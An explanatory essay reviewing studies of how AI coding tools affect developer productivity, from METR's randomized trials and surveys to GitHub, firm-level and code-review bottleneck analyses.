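The trial's biggest limitation today is the tools its developers used. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* notes that the agent in the trial had limited capabilities and that developers used it interactively rather than leaving it to work alone. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about handing whole tasks to an autonomous agent.

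### The repeat from August 2025

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to find out how the effect was changing. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported on it the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The method was much the same, but METR now paid $50 an hour. Over the year, open-source developers increasingly used agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

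This time, both groups took less time with AI on average:

| Group | Change in completion time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR's report on the second trial gives "a speedup of -18%" for the returning developers, which means that their tasks took 18% less time with AI. METR calculates the change by dividing the time with AI by the time without it and subtracting 1, so the slowdown in the first trial was +19%.

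Both new intervals include zero, so neither group's saving is statistically significant on its own. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a combined estimate of about 6% less time, with an interval from roughly 16% less to 5% more. The earlier 19% slowdown and the returning developers' 18% saving aren't directly comparable, because the 19% comes from all 16 original developers and the 18% from only the ten who came back, who may have differed from the other six from the start.

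The new developers had a smaller estimated saving than the returning developers. This is a little surprising because METR had recruited them from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where savings should be larger if the first trial's explanations are right. The intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance, but the second trial doesn't confirm that large, mature projects were the main cause of the slowdown.

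### Why METR doesn't trust the new numbers

METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because of selection effects, which distort results when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out.

More developers refused to take part this time because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One of the original participants was torn between helping with the research and using AI. The lower pay probably also led more developers to refuse. Those who refused tended to expect the most from AI, so their absence probably makes the estimate of time saved too low.

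Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. Leaving out these tasks also makes the estimated time saving too small. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has one task like that and four others that take two hours either way. If the developer submits only the four, the trial will show no saving, even though AI would cut the total for all five from 28 hours to 10.

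Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they mostly gave up on the slow ones, the finished tasks would understate how long work takes without AI, which would again hide some of the time AI saved. METR did not measure the size of this effect.

Developers who ran several agents at once also no longer knew what to count as time spent on a task, which could bias the results in either direction. Suppose a developer spends five minutes writing instructions, works on something else for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and then checks the result for ten minutes. If the developer reports all 55 minutes, the trial counts the 40 minutes of other work as time spent on the task and underestimates how much time AI saved. If the developer reports 15 minutes but also lost time switching between tasks, the trial overestimates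 the saving.

Differences in the finished work could also bias the result either way. Some developers said that code quality, or the amount of documentation and tests, depended on whether they could use AI. Extra tests take time but add value, whereas accepting worse code saves time but has drawbacks that the trial doesn't record.

METR concludes that the estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. This assumes that people who expect more from AI also gain more from it. The first trial showed how wrong such expectations can be on average, but it also found that AI slowed developers down less on tasks where they had expected larger savings, so their expectations had some predictive value. METR's view that the bias hides some of the benefit is therefore reasonable, though a developer's refusal to work without AI is poor evidence of how much time it saves.

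The new estimates are most useful for tasks that developers were still willing to do without AI, where the average time saving was probably modest. The study did not measure savings on the tasks developers withheld from it. Based partly on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI was probably saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

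### Trials with newer agents

METR has proposed several ways to address these problems. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for all their tasks or for none would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part. This design would also need more participants for the same precision, because differences between developers would no longer cancel out.

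Researchers can also give everyone the same task, as in the trials with freelancers and at Google. Participants then can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best, but the researchers have to choose a task that resembles real work.

A trial of this kind ran from 6 July to 8 August 2026 at a large IT services and consulting firm based in India. According to its registry entry, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, each employee took part for one day, in two three-and-a-half-hour blocks of seven programming tasks each. They added features to an internal application whose source code had never been online, so models could not have learned it from public code. Hidden unit tests graded the results.

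The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups: no AI, GitHub Copilot with only Claude Haiku (Anthropic's smaller model), or Copilot with a choice of Claude models that included the stronger Sonnet and Opus. This design can separate the effect of having AI from the effect of having a better model. Giving up AI for a day is also easier than giving it up for half of one's work over months. The registry entry describes the design but not the results. Unit tests also can't show whether a reviewer would accept the code.

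METR has also tried a fixed task, but without a group that worked by hand. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, or 45% less time.

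The pilot shows how much the choice of model can matter, even between two models released in the same year. It doesn't show how long the task would have taken without AI, and the 45% can't simply be added to the savings in the earlier trial. Making a program faster also has a clear score, so an agent can try one change after another and measure each result. The maintainers in the 2025 trial had to satisfy human reviewers as well.

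## How else has the effect on productivity been measured?

Randomized trials have become harder to run because many developers now refuse to do part of their work without AI or, as METR found, withhold the tasks best suited to it. Researchers and companies therefore also use surveys, records of agent sessions and counts of code. The results range from less than an hour saved per week to 45 times as much code per engineer, largely because these methods measure different things.

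### 187 measures of productivity

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers and industry reports on how AI assistants affect developers. It found 187 markers, meaning anything a study uses to gauge productivity or a related outcome such as stress. A typical study used about five. Even studies that share a marker can be hard to compare. To assess completion time, for example, some researchers timed the work, some asked developers to rate the change on a scale, and others drew conclusions from interviews.

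Most of the common measures of productivity can rise without the team achieving more. Lines of code measure how much text a developer adds or changes. The red invoices need only one short comparison in the right function. An agent that instead copies the whole function and adds needless error handling produces many more lines and a slightly worse project. The number of commits measures how often someone saves work, so an agent that saves after every step can turn one commit into six.

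The number of tasks closed is closer to what customers notice, but a team can raise it by splitting one task into three. Repairs raise it too. If an agent's change delays reminder emails and a developer fixes the delay, the fix counts as a second closed task even though it only corrects the first.

Time saved measures effort, and to calculate it someone has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Even a correct estimate doesn't show whether the work was worth doing or how the developer used the time saved.

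Satisfaction surveys measure developers' experience of working with a tool. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed survey answers about GitHub Copilot from nearly 3,000 developers at the bank BNY Mellon. Of these, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week, or under 2.5% of a 40-hour week. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied despite reporting savings of no more than about half an hour a week, while over 100 who reported saving more than two hours were neutral or dissatisfied.

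Interviews with 11 of the bank's developers suggest why. Several valued being able to solve problems without interrupting a colleague or searching the web, which may save little time but makes the day more pleasant. They also cared about frustration and about how easily others could review their code. A satisfaction score can therefore reflect a real benefit, but it is a poor measure of output.

The choice of marker also affects how positive the results look. In the papers that set out to study productivity, Wittig and colleagues counted 167 results, of which 63% were positive and 10% negative. Results based on developers' perceptions were positive in 71% of cases, compared with 55% of those based on objective measurements. Some of this difference may come from questions that can't properly record a loss. A developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the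 AI tool" may have noticed no change or may have become slower. The comparison is rough, because several results often came from the same paper, and a tiny gain counted as much as a huge one.

### METR's survey: three times the speed, up to twice the value

Suppose a researcher spends one hour of an eight-hour day getting an agent to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken 15 hours by hand, and the other seven on work that AI doesn't speed up. All of that day's work would have taken 22 hours without AI, so the researcher worked 2.75 times as fast. But if the dashboard was worth only about as much to the project as an hour of ordinary work, the day was no more valuable than a day without AI.

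Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about AI's effect on their work, asking about speed and value separately because the two can differ. About a quarter of them were software engineers and a fifth were researchers. Most of the others were academics, PhD students, founders or managers. The median answer for speed was 3x, or 67% less time for the same tasks. For value, the median was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question.

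METR asked about value in three ways. Participants estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of last month's value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answers two months to the first question should answer half to the third, but the answers to these two questions didn't match well, which suggests that many people find such quantities hard to estimate.

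The participants aren't representative of developers. METR found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of those it emailed took part. About 70% of participants were paid, with an average payment of $200. Half of the participants regularly used Claude Code, and people who used AI more reported larger gains. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to answer a long survey about it.

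METR has other reasons to doubt the size of the gains. Its own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew that developers in its first trial had overestimated how much time AI saved them. METR also examined the accounts of seven participants who had claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had public results that METR could check, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two other accounts seemed doubtful, and two contained too little information to judge. The seventh participant seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that this had increased the quantity of work more than its value.

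Participants' median estimate of the gain was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. METR's first trial, from roughly the same period as the 2025 estimate, found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. That trial involved other people working on large projects they knew well, so 1.3x could still be right for this group. But the estimate is weak evidence because it relies on people's memory of a year earlier, and the tools had improved a great deal since.

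Surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments. Wishful thinking alone is too simple an explanation, because most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when the tools were better. METR's survey is more convincing about whether speed or value changed more than about how much either changed.

### Estimating time savings from agent sessions

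Session records don't depend on people remembering what they did, as surveys do. METR used the 5,305 Claude Code transcripts described earlier to estimate that the seven staff members spent 33% to 92% less time on those tasks, which corresponds to working about 1.5 to 13 times as fast.

The transcripts contain evidence of how long people spent working with AI, but how long the same work would have taken without it has to be estimated. The language model GPT-4o shortened each transcript by summarising the agent's actions while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then identified which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the context would have needed to produce the same results.

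METR told GPT-5 not to count work that existed only because of the agent. Suppose a developer asks the agent for a new report, watches it introduce and fix a small bug, approves the result, and then starts a second report but abandons it. GPT-5 should count the time an engineer would need for the first report, but no time for the bug or the abandoned report. It should also count no time for setting up agents.

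METR checked the estimates against 34 made by people. METR's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, though some were further off. That is accurate enough to distinguish a gain of 1x from one of 10x or 100x, but too rough to rank people with similar results. The human estimates are also an imperfect standard, because nobody had done the same tasks without AI.

METR treats the results as a soft upper bound on the real gain, for several reasons:

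- People mostly use Claude Code where they expect it to help. The rest of their work, where AI may save nothing, isn't in the transcripts.
- Some of the work had little value, and nobody would have done it by hand.
- METR's staff specialise, so they would often have needed less time than the experienced engineer GPT-5 had in mind.
- GPT-5 usually gave longer times than people did. It tended to treat a task as successful if the user simply left, and because it saw each transcript separately, it could miss that a later session had undone or repeated the work.

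To further check the transcript method, METR asked several of the seven to estimate their own gain on particular days. All gave lower figures than the method did. Since developers in METR's first trial had overestimated their savings, this is fairly strong evidence that the method's figures are too high.

The bound is soft because the transcripts also leave out work with chat tools and other agents, where someone could have gained more. METR thinks larger gains there are unlikely for these seven people.

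### What a saving on some tasks does to the whole job

METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours of the day coding with Claude Code and four in meetings. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the researcher does in four hours what would have taken 16 by hand. Including the meetings, the day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so output is 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 times as high.

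The result is smaller when calculated from the working day before AI. If that day also had four hours of coding and four of meetings, and the same coding now takes one hour, the whole day's work takes five hours instead of eight. That is 37.5% less time, or 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 times as fast.

If s is the share of hours spent on the faster tasks and k is how many times faster they have become, the two calculations are:

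gain on today's tasks = s × k + (1 − s) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 = 2.5

gain on the old tasks = 1 / (s / k + (1 − s)) = 1 / (0.125 + 0.5) = 1.6

Both figures can be true of the same person using the same tool. The 2.5 figure counts all the extra code at full value, including code that wasn't worth writing by hand, while the 1.6 figure leaves out anything the person does with the three hours that AI frees up.

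METR (2026) argues that the gain in value normally lies between these two figures. Where it falls depends on how useful extra code is if the amount of other work stays the same. As an illustration, METR calculates value by multiplying the amounts of two kinds of work and taking the square root. Under that rule, four times as much code with the same amount of other work is worth √4 = 2 times as much.

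The gap between the two figures grows as AI gets faster. If the coding in this example became 13 times as fast, which is the highest gain in the transcript study, the gain would be 7x on today's tasks and about 1.9x on the old tasks. The gain on the old tasks can never exceed 2x, because the meetings still take up half of the old day. Asking people how long today's work would have taken without AI will therefore produce a much higher figure than asking how much sooner they would finish last year's work with AI, even if everyone answers accurately.

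METR's argument depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task and dividing their time accordingly. If they use AI for fun, or believe it saves time when it doesn't, the gain in value can fall outside the range.

### Anthropic: 45 times the code, twice the pace

The two measures that differ most both concern Anthropic. In the October filing mentioned earlier, the company reported that the daily amount of code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level. Ten days later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

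Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises a study in which METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

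Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR's overall judgement was a doubling, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration.

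A simple reason for the gap between 45 and two is that improving a model takes more than writing code. Researchers also choose which experiments to run, wait for them to finish and interpret the results. Some of Anthropic's engineers work on products, and their code may not improve the models' scores.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to calculate how much more research an increase in code implies. The starting point was an earlier Anthropic figure: in the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helped only with code, and used the same kind of rule as in the example above:

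research output per person = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as high

Kwa found that this result hardly depends on whether code can replace other work. If code can't, researchers will have moved their time away from coding, so an eightfold rise in code means coding became much faster and freed many hours for other work. If it can, they will have moved time into coding, and a much smaller gain per hour explains the same rise. The result stayed between about 2.75 and 2.9 under a wide range of assumptions. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and Kwa settled on about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

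Developers may also produce more lines because their code is wordier. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added roughly 1.8 times as many lines with it (95% interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code is wordier to the same degree, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to around 2x. Some code is also barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check.

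Doubling research output per person less than doubles the pace of progress, because experiments need computing power as well as people. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace is proportional to output per person raised to the power of 0.55. By that rule, 2.8 times as much output per person makes progress about 1.8 times as fast if computing power stays the same.

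The same steps bring the newer figure of 45 much closer to METR's estimate. The square root of 45 is about 6.7, and 6.7^0.55 is about 2.8. Dividing 45 by 1.8 first, to allow for wordier code, gives about 2.4. Both results are within the range that METR would not have found surprising. This is only a rough illustration, since the filing counts engineers instead of all contributors and uses a different base year. Changing the assumptions also matters more here: it hardly affected the result for eight, but for 45 it gives anything from about 2x to 4x. Still, the calculation shows that both figures can be right.

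People's limited attention is probably another part of the explanation. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many responded by building tools to monitor the agents. These tools are useful, but they add code without directly improving a model.

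Anthropic's own measures had already differed in the spring. According to Kwa, the median employee in a March survey estimated a fourfold increase in output. In April, the company said AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling. These figures don't contradict each other, because an employee's output, a company's code and the pace of its research are different quantities.

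Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions and describe the missing evidence in general terms, but it noted that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

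Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the missing material includes an analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help explain why so much more code has only doubled the pace. The unreleased models also matter, because judging only by the models Anthropic has released, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos in the spring, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

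## Does faster coding lead to more released software?

Faster coding leads to more released software, but releases rise far less than the amount of code. In one large study of GitHub developers, three generations of AI tools together raised commits by about 180% but releases by about 30%. Companies that adopted coding agents also wrote much more code, but the number of tasks they finished rose modestly at most. Review seems to cause part of the gap, because people still read most changes before release.

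### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They dated each developer's first use of Copilot from Microsoft's internal data, and the adoption of other tools from public traces such as Claude Code's instruction file.

The researchers compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers from exactly one year earlier. They might match a developer who adopted Claude Code on 10 June 2025 with one who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024 and had made a similar number of commits over the previous 12 weeks. They did not use developers who had apparently not adopted a tool by the same date, because many of those probably used AI without leaving a trace. They then measured each person's weekly output relative to that person's own earlier average.

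The table shows the estimated changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimentation had passed:

| Weekly output | Code completion | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
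| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

The last column adds the three effects together, because developers who use a newer kind of tool usually keep the older ones. For commits, the running total is about 40% with code completion, 140% with interactive agents as well, and 180% with all three. But no group of developers in the study went through all three steps. The code completion figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 and averaged 18 commits a week, while the agent figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025 and averaged about six. The totals are therefore a rough guide to what one developer would gain.

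Wordier code explains some of the increase in lines, but not why commits rise so much more than releases. More frequent saving doesn't seem to explain that gap either, because the average commit did not get smaller. Autonomous agents are the one clear exception to the downward pattern. They increased pull requests more than commits, probably because they open pull requests themselves. Agents can't publish a release, so the release total includes only the other two kinds of tool.

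### How much of the increase is due to AI?

Developers often try a new tool when they start a new project, and they would have written more code in those weeks anyway. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two products without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages a program so that it runs the same way on different computers). Commits jumped after adoption in both cases, then fell within about five weeks. They settled at an estimated 14% above the comparison group for GitHub Pro, which the researchers treat as no effect, and 23% for Docker, which may itself make developers more productive.

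An error of that size would matter little for the 109% increase in commits for interactive agents, but it could account for a good part of the 36% increase for code completion. The researchers do consider the 36% estimate consistent with the company trials by Cui and colleagues, which found about 26% more pull requests, although the researchers' own figure for pull requests is only 11%.

Two other checks suggest that the tools caused much of the increase. First, adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption. Second, among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect rose sharply when a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025. Early Copilot users, whose model did not change during the period, showed no such rise.

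The data cover only public projects. According to Microsoft's records, about 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent in November 2025 could be identified from public traces. But those users used the agent in public projects 73% of the time, so the study probably captures most of what its participants did.

The headline percentages overstate the effect on the total amount of code because they count every developer equally. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter.

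The release figure is also based on only 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code adopters. A percentage change needs a starting value, so the researchers had to leave out everyone who had published no release in the 11 weeks before adoption. This excludes anyone who published a first release thanks to Claude Code, so the true effect on releases could be larger. Counting releases also misses changes in their size. A team that publishes a new version on the first of every month will still publish 12 a year, even if each one contains twice as many improvements.

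These problems don't explain the whole decline. The project figures still include nearly all Claude Code adopters, and the effect on projects was 49%, compared with 199% on commits.

### Why extra code has a limited effect

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model that has six stages: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage combines what the previous stage produced with effort of its own, such as reading a change, testing it and deciding how it fits with the rest. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, while the effort at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output is then multiplied by:

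[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number θ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly a stage's output responds to a small increase in what it receives. If θ is 0.5, 1% more code produces about 0.5% more output at the next stage. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of effort. When σ is close to zero, a stage needs code and effort in nearly fixed proportions, so more code helps little unless someone also has more time to deal with it.

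The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Taking θ = 0.5 as an illustration, doubling the code gives:

[0.5 × 2⁻³ + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

The next stage therefore produces 21% more. Ten times as much code raises its output by just under 26%. With unlimited code, the term with A disappears and the result is 0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26, so more code alone can't raise the next stage's output by more than 26%.

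This limit depends heavily on σ. With the same θ, it would be 100% if σ were 0.5 and 700% if σ were 0.75, and there would be no limit if σ were 1 or more.

The researchers chose σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75 because these values best match the results for code completion, which directly affects only the first stage. Starting with the measured 228% increase in lines and applying the formula five times gives predictions close to what they found:

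| Stage | Predicted increase | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

With these values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9% after five stages. Interactive agents raised them by 20%, which suggests that they do more than produce code. They can also help with later stages, for example by summarising a change for its reviewer. If that explains the difference, a tool that saves a little time close to the release could be more useful than one that saves a lot of typing.

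The model is a simplification, and the researchers describe its numbers as suggestive. They fitted two values to five measurements and assumed that every stage works the same way. They also held human effort fixed, but a team with too much code to review can move people from writing to reviewing. The good fit shows that bottlenecks could produce the measured pattern, but other explanations could also fit the data.

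### More apps, but no more use

A release on GitHub may never reach anyone outside the project, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people download software. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by the middle of 2026, though this growth began before agents became common. New apps on Google Play fell for a long time, to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

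Total use of new software did not increase. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new products received in their first three months. Between 2024 and 2025, the total stayed about the same on the App Store and Google Play and kept falling on the Chrome store. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

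It seems too strong to conclude, as the researchers do, that the extra apps did not even help people find software that suited them better. If the share of new apps that find at least a small audience fell from 21% to 14%, the number of such apps still rises when total launches grow by more than half. Someone with an unusual need may benefit from one of them without spending more time on apps.

The flat totals could mean that many new apps are poor, or that people have no more attention to give. The data can't separate these explanations, and three months may be too short for a good app to become known. App stores also leave out software that companies write for themselves or for business customers, which includes much of what professional developers produce.

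### Finished work in hundreds of companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines commercial software directly, using data from Jellyfish, a company whose product tracks the work of engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, including commits, meetings and issue updates, from January 2021 to March 2026.

The firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and small trials took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences, as in the study of Cursor, to compare firms that had adopted a tool with firms that had not yet done so. This works if the delays were unrelated to how fast a firm would otherwise have grown.

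After firms adopted agents, developers wrote 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests. With older AI assistants, the increases were 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the increase in commits was statistically significant. These effects are smaller than those on GitHub, at least partly because they are averages over everyone at a firm, including people who rarely used the tools.

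To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted the issues that each firm resolved in Jira, a program for tracking tasks. An issue normally counts as resolved once its code is running in the live product. They also counted completed "epics", groups of issues that make up a whole feature or project. Neither number rose significantly after firms adopted agents, and the results ruled out an increase in output of more than 12%.

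A stable count could hide real progress if AI had led teams to put more work into each issue. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time. The prediction may miss improvements such as clearer code or better tests for the same feature. In a commentary on an earlier version of the research, Jellyfish suggested that teams may spend the time they save on testing and more thorough reviews, or may use AI mostly for low-risk maintenance. Such work can bring benefits later without adding to the number of new features.

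Chen and Stratton revised their paper on 14 November. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that the new version covers 655 firms and runs until August 2026. In this version, agents raised lines of code by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%. The increase in resolved issues is borderline statistically significant, but it exceeds the 12% increase that the August version had ruled out. The higher figure does not prove that agents became more effective during 2026, because the sample of firms also changed. Still, "no effect on finished work" is now a poor summary of the evidence.

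In the revision, the number of Jira bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption. We might expect fewer bugs if firms had put most of the time they saved into improving software quality, although Jira reports are an incomplete record of faults.

### Does review hold the work up?

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap mainly to code review. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the August version, the average review took 49% longer after firms adopted agents. Reviewers left 35% more comments per pull request and asked for changes to about 25% of pull requests, up from 13%, although the pull requests had not become significantly larger.

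The November figures are similar. Woodruff reports that the time from opening a pull request to its approval rose by 56%. Pull requests waited about 60% longer for a reviewer, and the reviews themselves lengthened by almost as much. Firms also moved people towards reviewing. Time spent on coding fell by an estimated 23%, while time spent on review rose by 43%.

Review limits output only if more changes arrive than reviewers can handle. If developers open 12 pull requests a week and their colleagues can review ten, the queue grows by two every week and the team still finishes ten. Longer waits alone don't prove that this is happening. If each review takes a day longer but reviewers keep up with new pull requests, the team finishes every change a day later but completes just as many each month. Longer waits, more requests for changes and a shift of labour towards review are all consistent with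 review limiting output, but none of them measures how much more the firms would finish if review were faster.

In an extreme case, an engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior colleague could approve changes to the project, and that this colleague looked at the engineer's work about once a week. The company had also begun to require senior approval for AI-generated code. Stricter rules could therefore explain some of the delays even if the code was no worse than before, although this company introduced its rule because faults in AI-generated code had caused outages.

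A firm can't easily solve the problem by hiring more reviewers. In the November data, 83% of reviews came from people who already knew the code, compared with the 17% expected if firms picked reviewers at random. On the invoice team, a new colleague could check that the date comparison is correct but might not know that the reminder emails depend on it.

### A company that ordered twice the output

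In June 2025, the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized software company told developers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code without limits on use. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

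The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The announcement itself had little effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then grew further with continued use.

AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers who were not using AI in the same month, and estimated that adopting AI and continuing to use it had raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time. AI could have caused that too, for example by automatically reviewing everyone's code, but so could some other change at the company. The estimate is also uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI, and productive developers may have used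 it more.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller ones. The number of features and bug fixes rose faster than the number of pull requests as a whole, so developers were not mainly adding routine changes. They worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. The increase was 44% in projects created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance.

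The company achieved this by reducing human review. Pull requests more than tripled as the company grew, while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had to handle twice as many. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

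The company still merged most of its pull requests, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on outages or on how easy the code was to maintain. They also had no records of finished issues, so the study can't show whether customers received twice as many improvements.

The typical firm in Chen and Stratton's data instead put more people on review and accepted longer waits. Together, the two studies suggest that a company can get more changes through if it relaxes human review. They don't show how many of the extra changes are useful, or how many faults the missing reviews would have caught.

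### Can AI take over the reviewing?

Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that human review is no longer necessary because agents can achieve every goal of code review at lower cost and in greater volume. In Monperrus's view, requiring a person to approve everything an agent writes won't work, because people can't keep up and their approval no longer provides real assurance.

The company with the doubled target lends some support to the second point. About half of its pull requests received a human approval without a written comment, which may mean that the reviewer hardly read the code. The company offers less support for the claim that agents can do the whole job, because human reviews became rarer but did not disappear, and nobody compared the faults that people and AI reviewers found in the same changes.

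An AI reviewer may also lack the same information as the agent that wrote the code, such as an unwritten rule that customers are allowed to see only their own invoices. A colleague who has worked on the product for years is more likely to know such rules.

There is little measured evidence that AI review speeds up a team. Jellyfish compared 18 of its own developers who used an AI reviewer called Bugbot with 54 who did not, over 53 days in early 2026. The users opened 38.2 pull requests each, compared with 18.4 for the others, and received a first response sooner. However, their typical pull request took 17.8 hours to complete, compared with 5.5 hours for the others. Jellyfish thinks this is because the users had more pull requests competing for human reviewers' attention.

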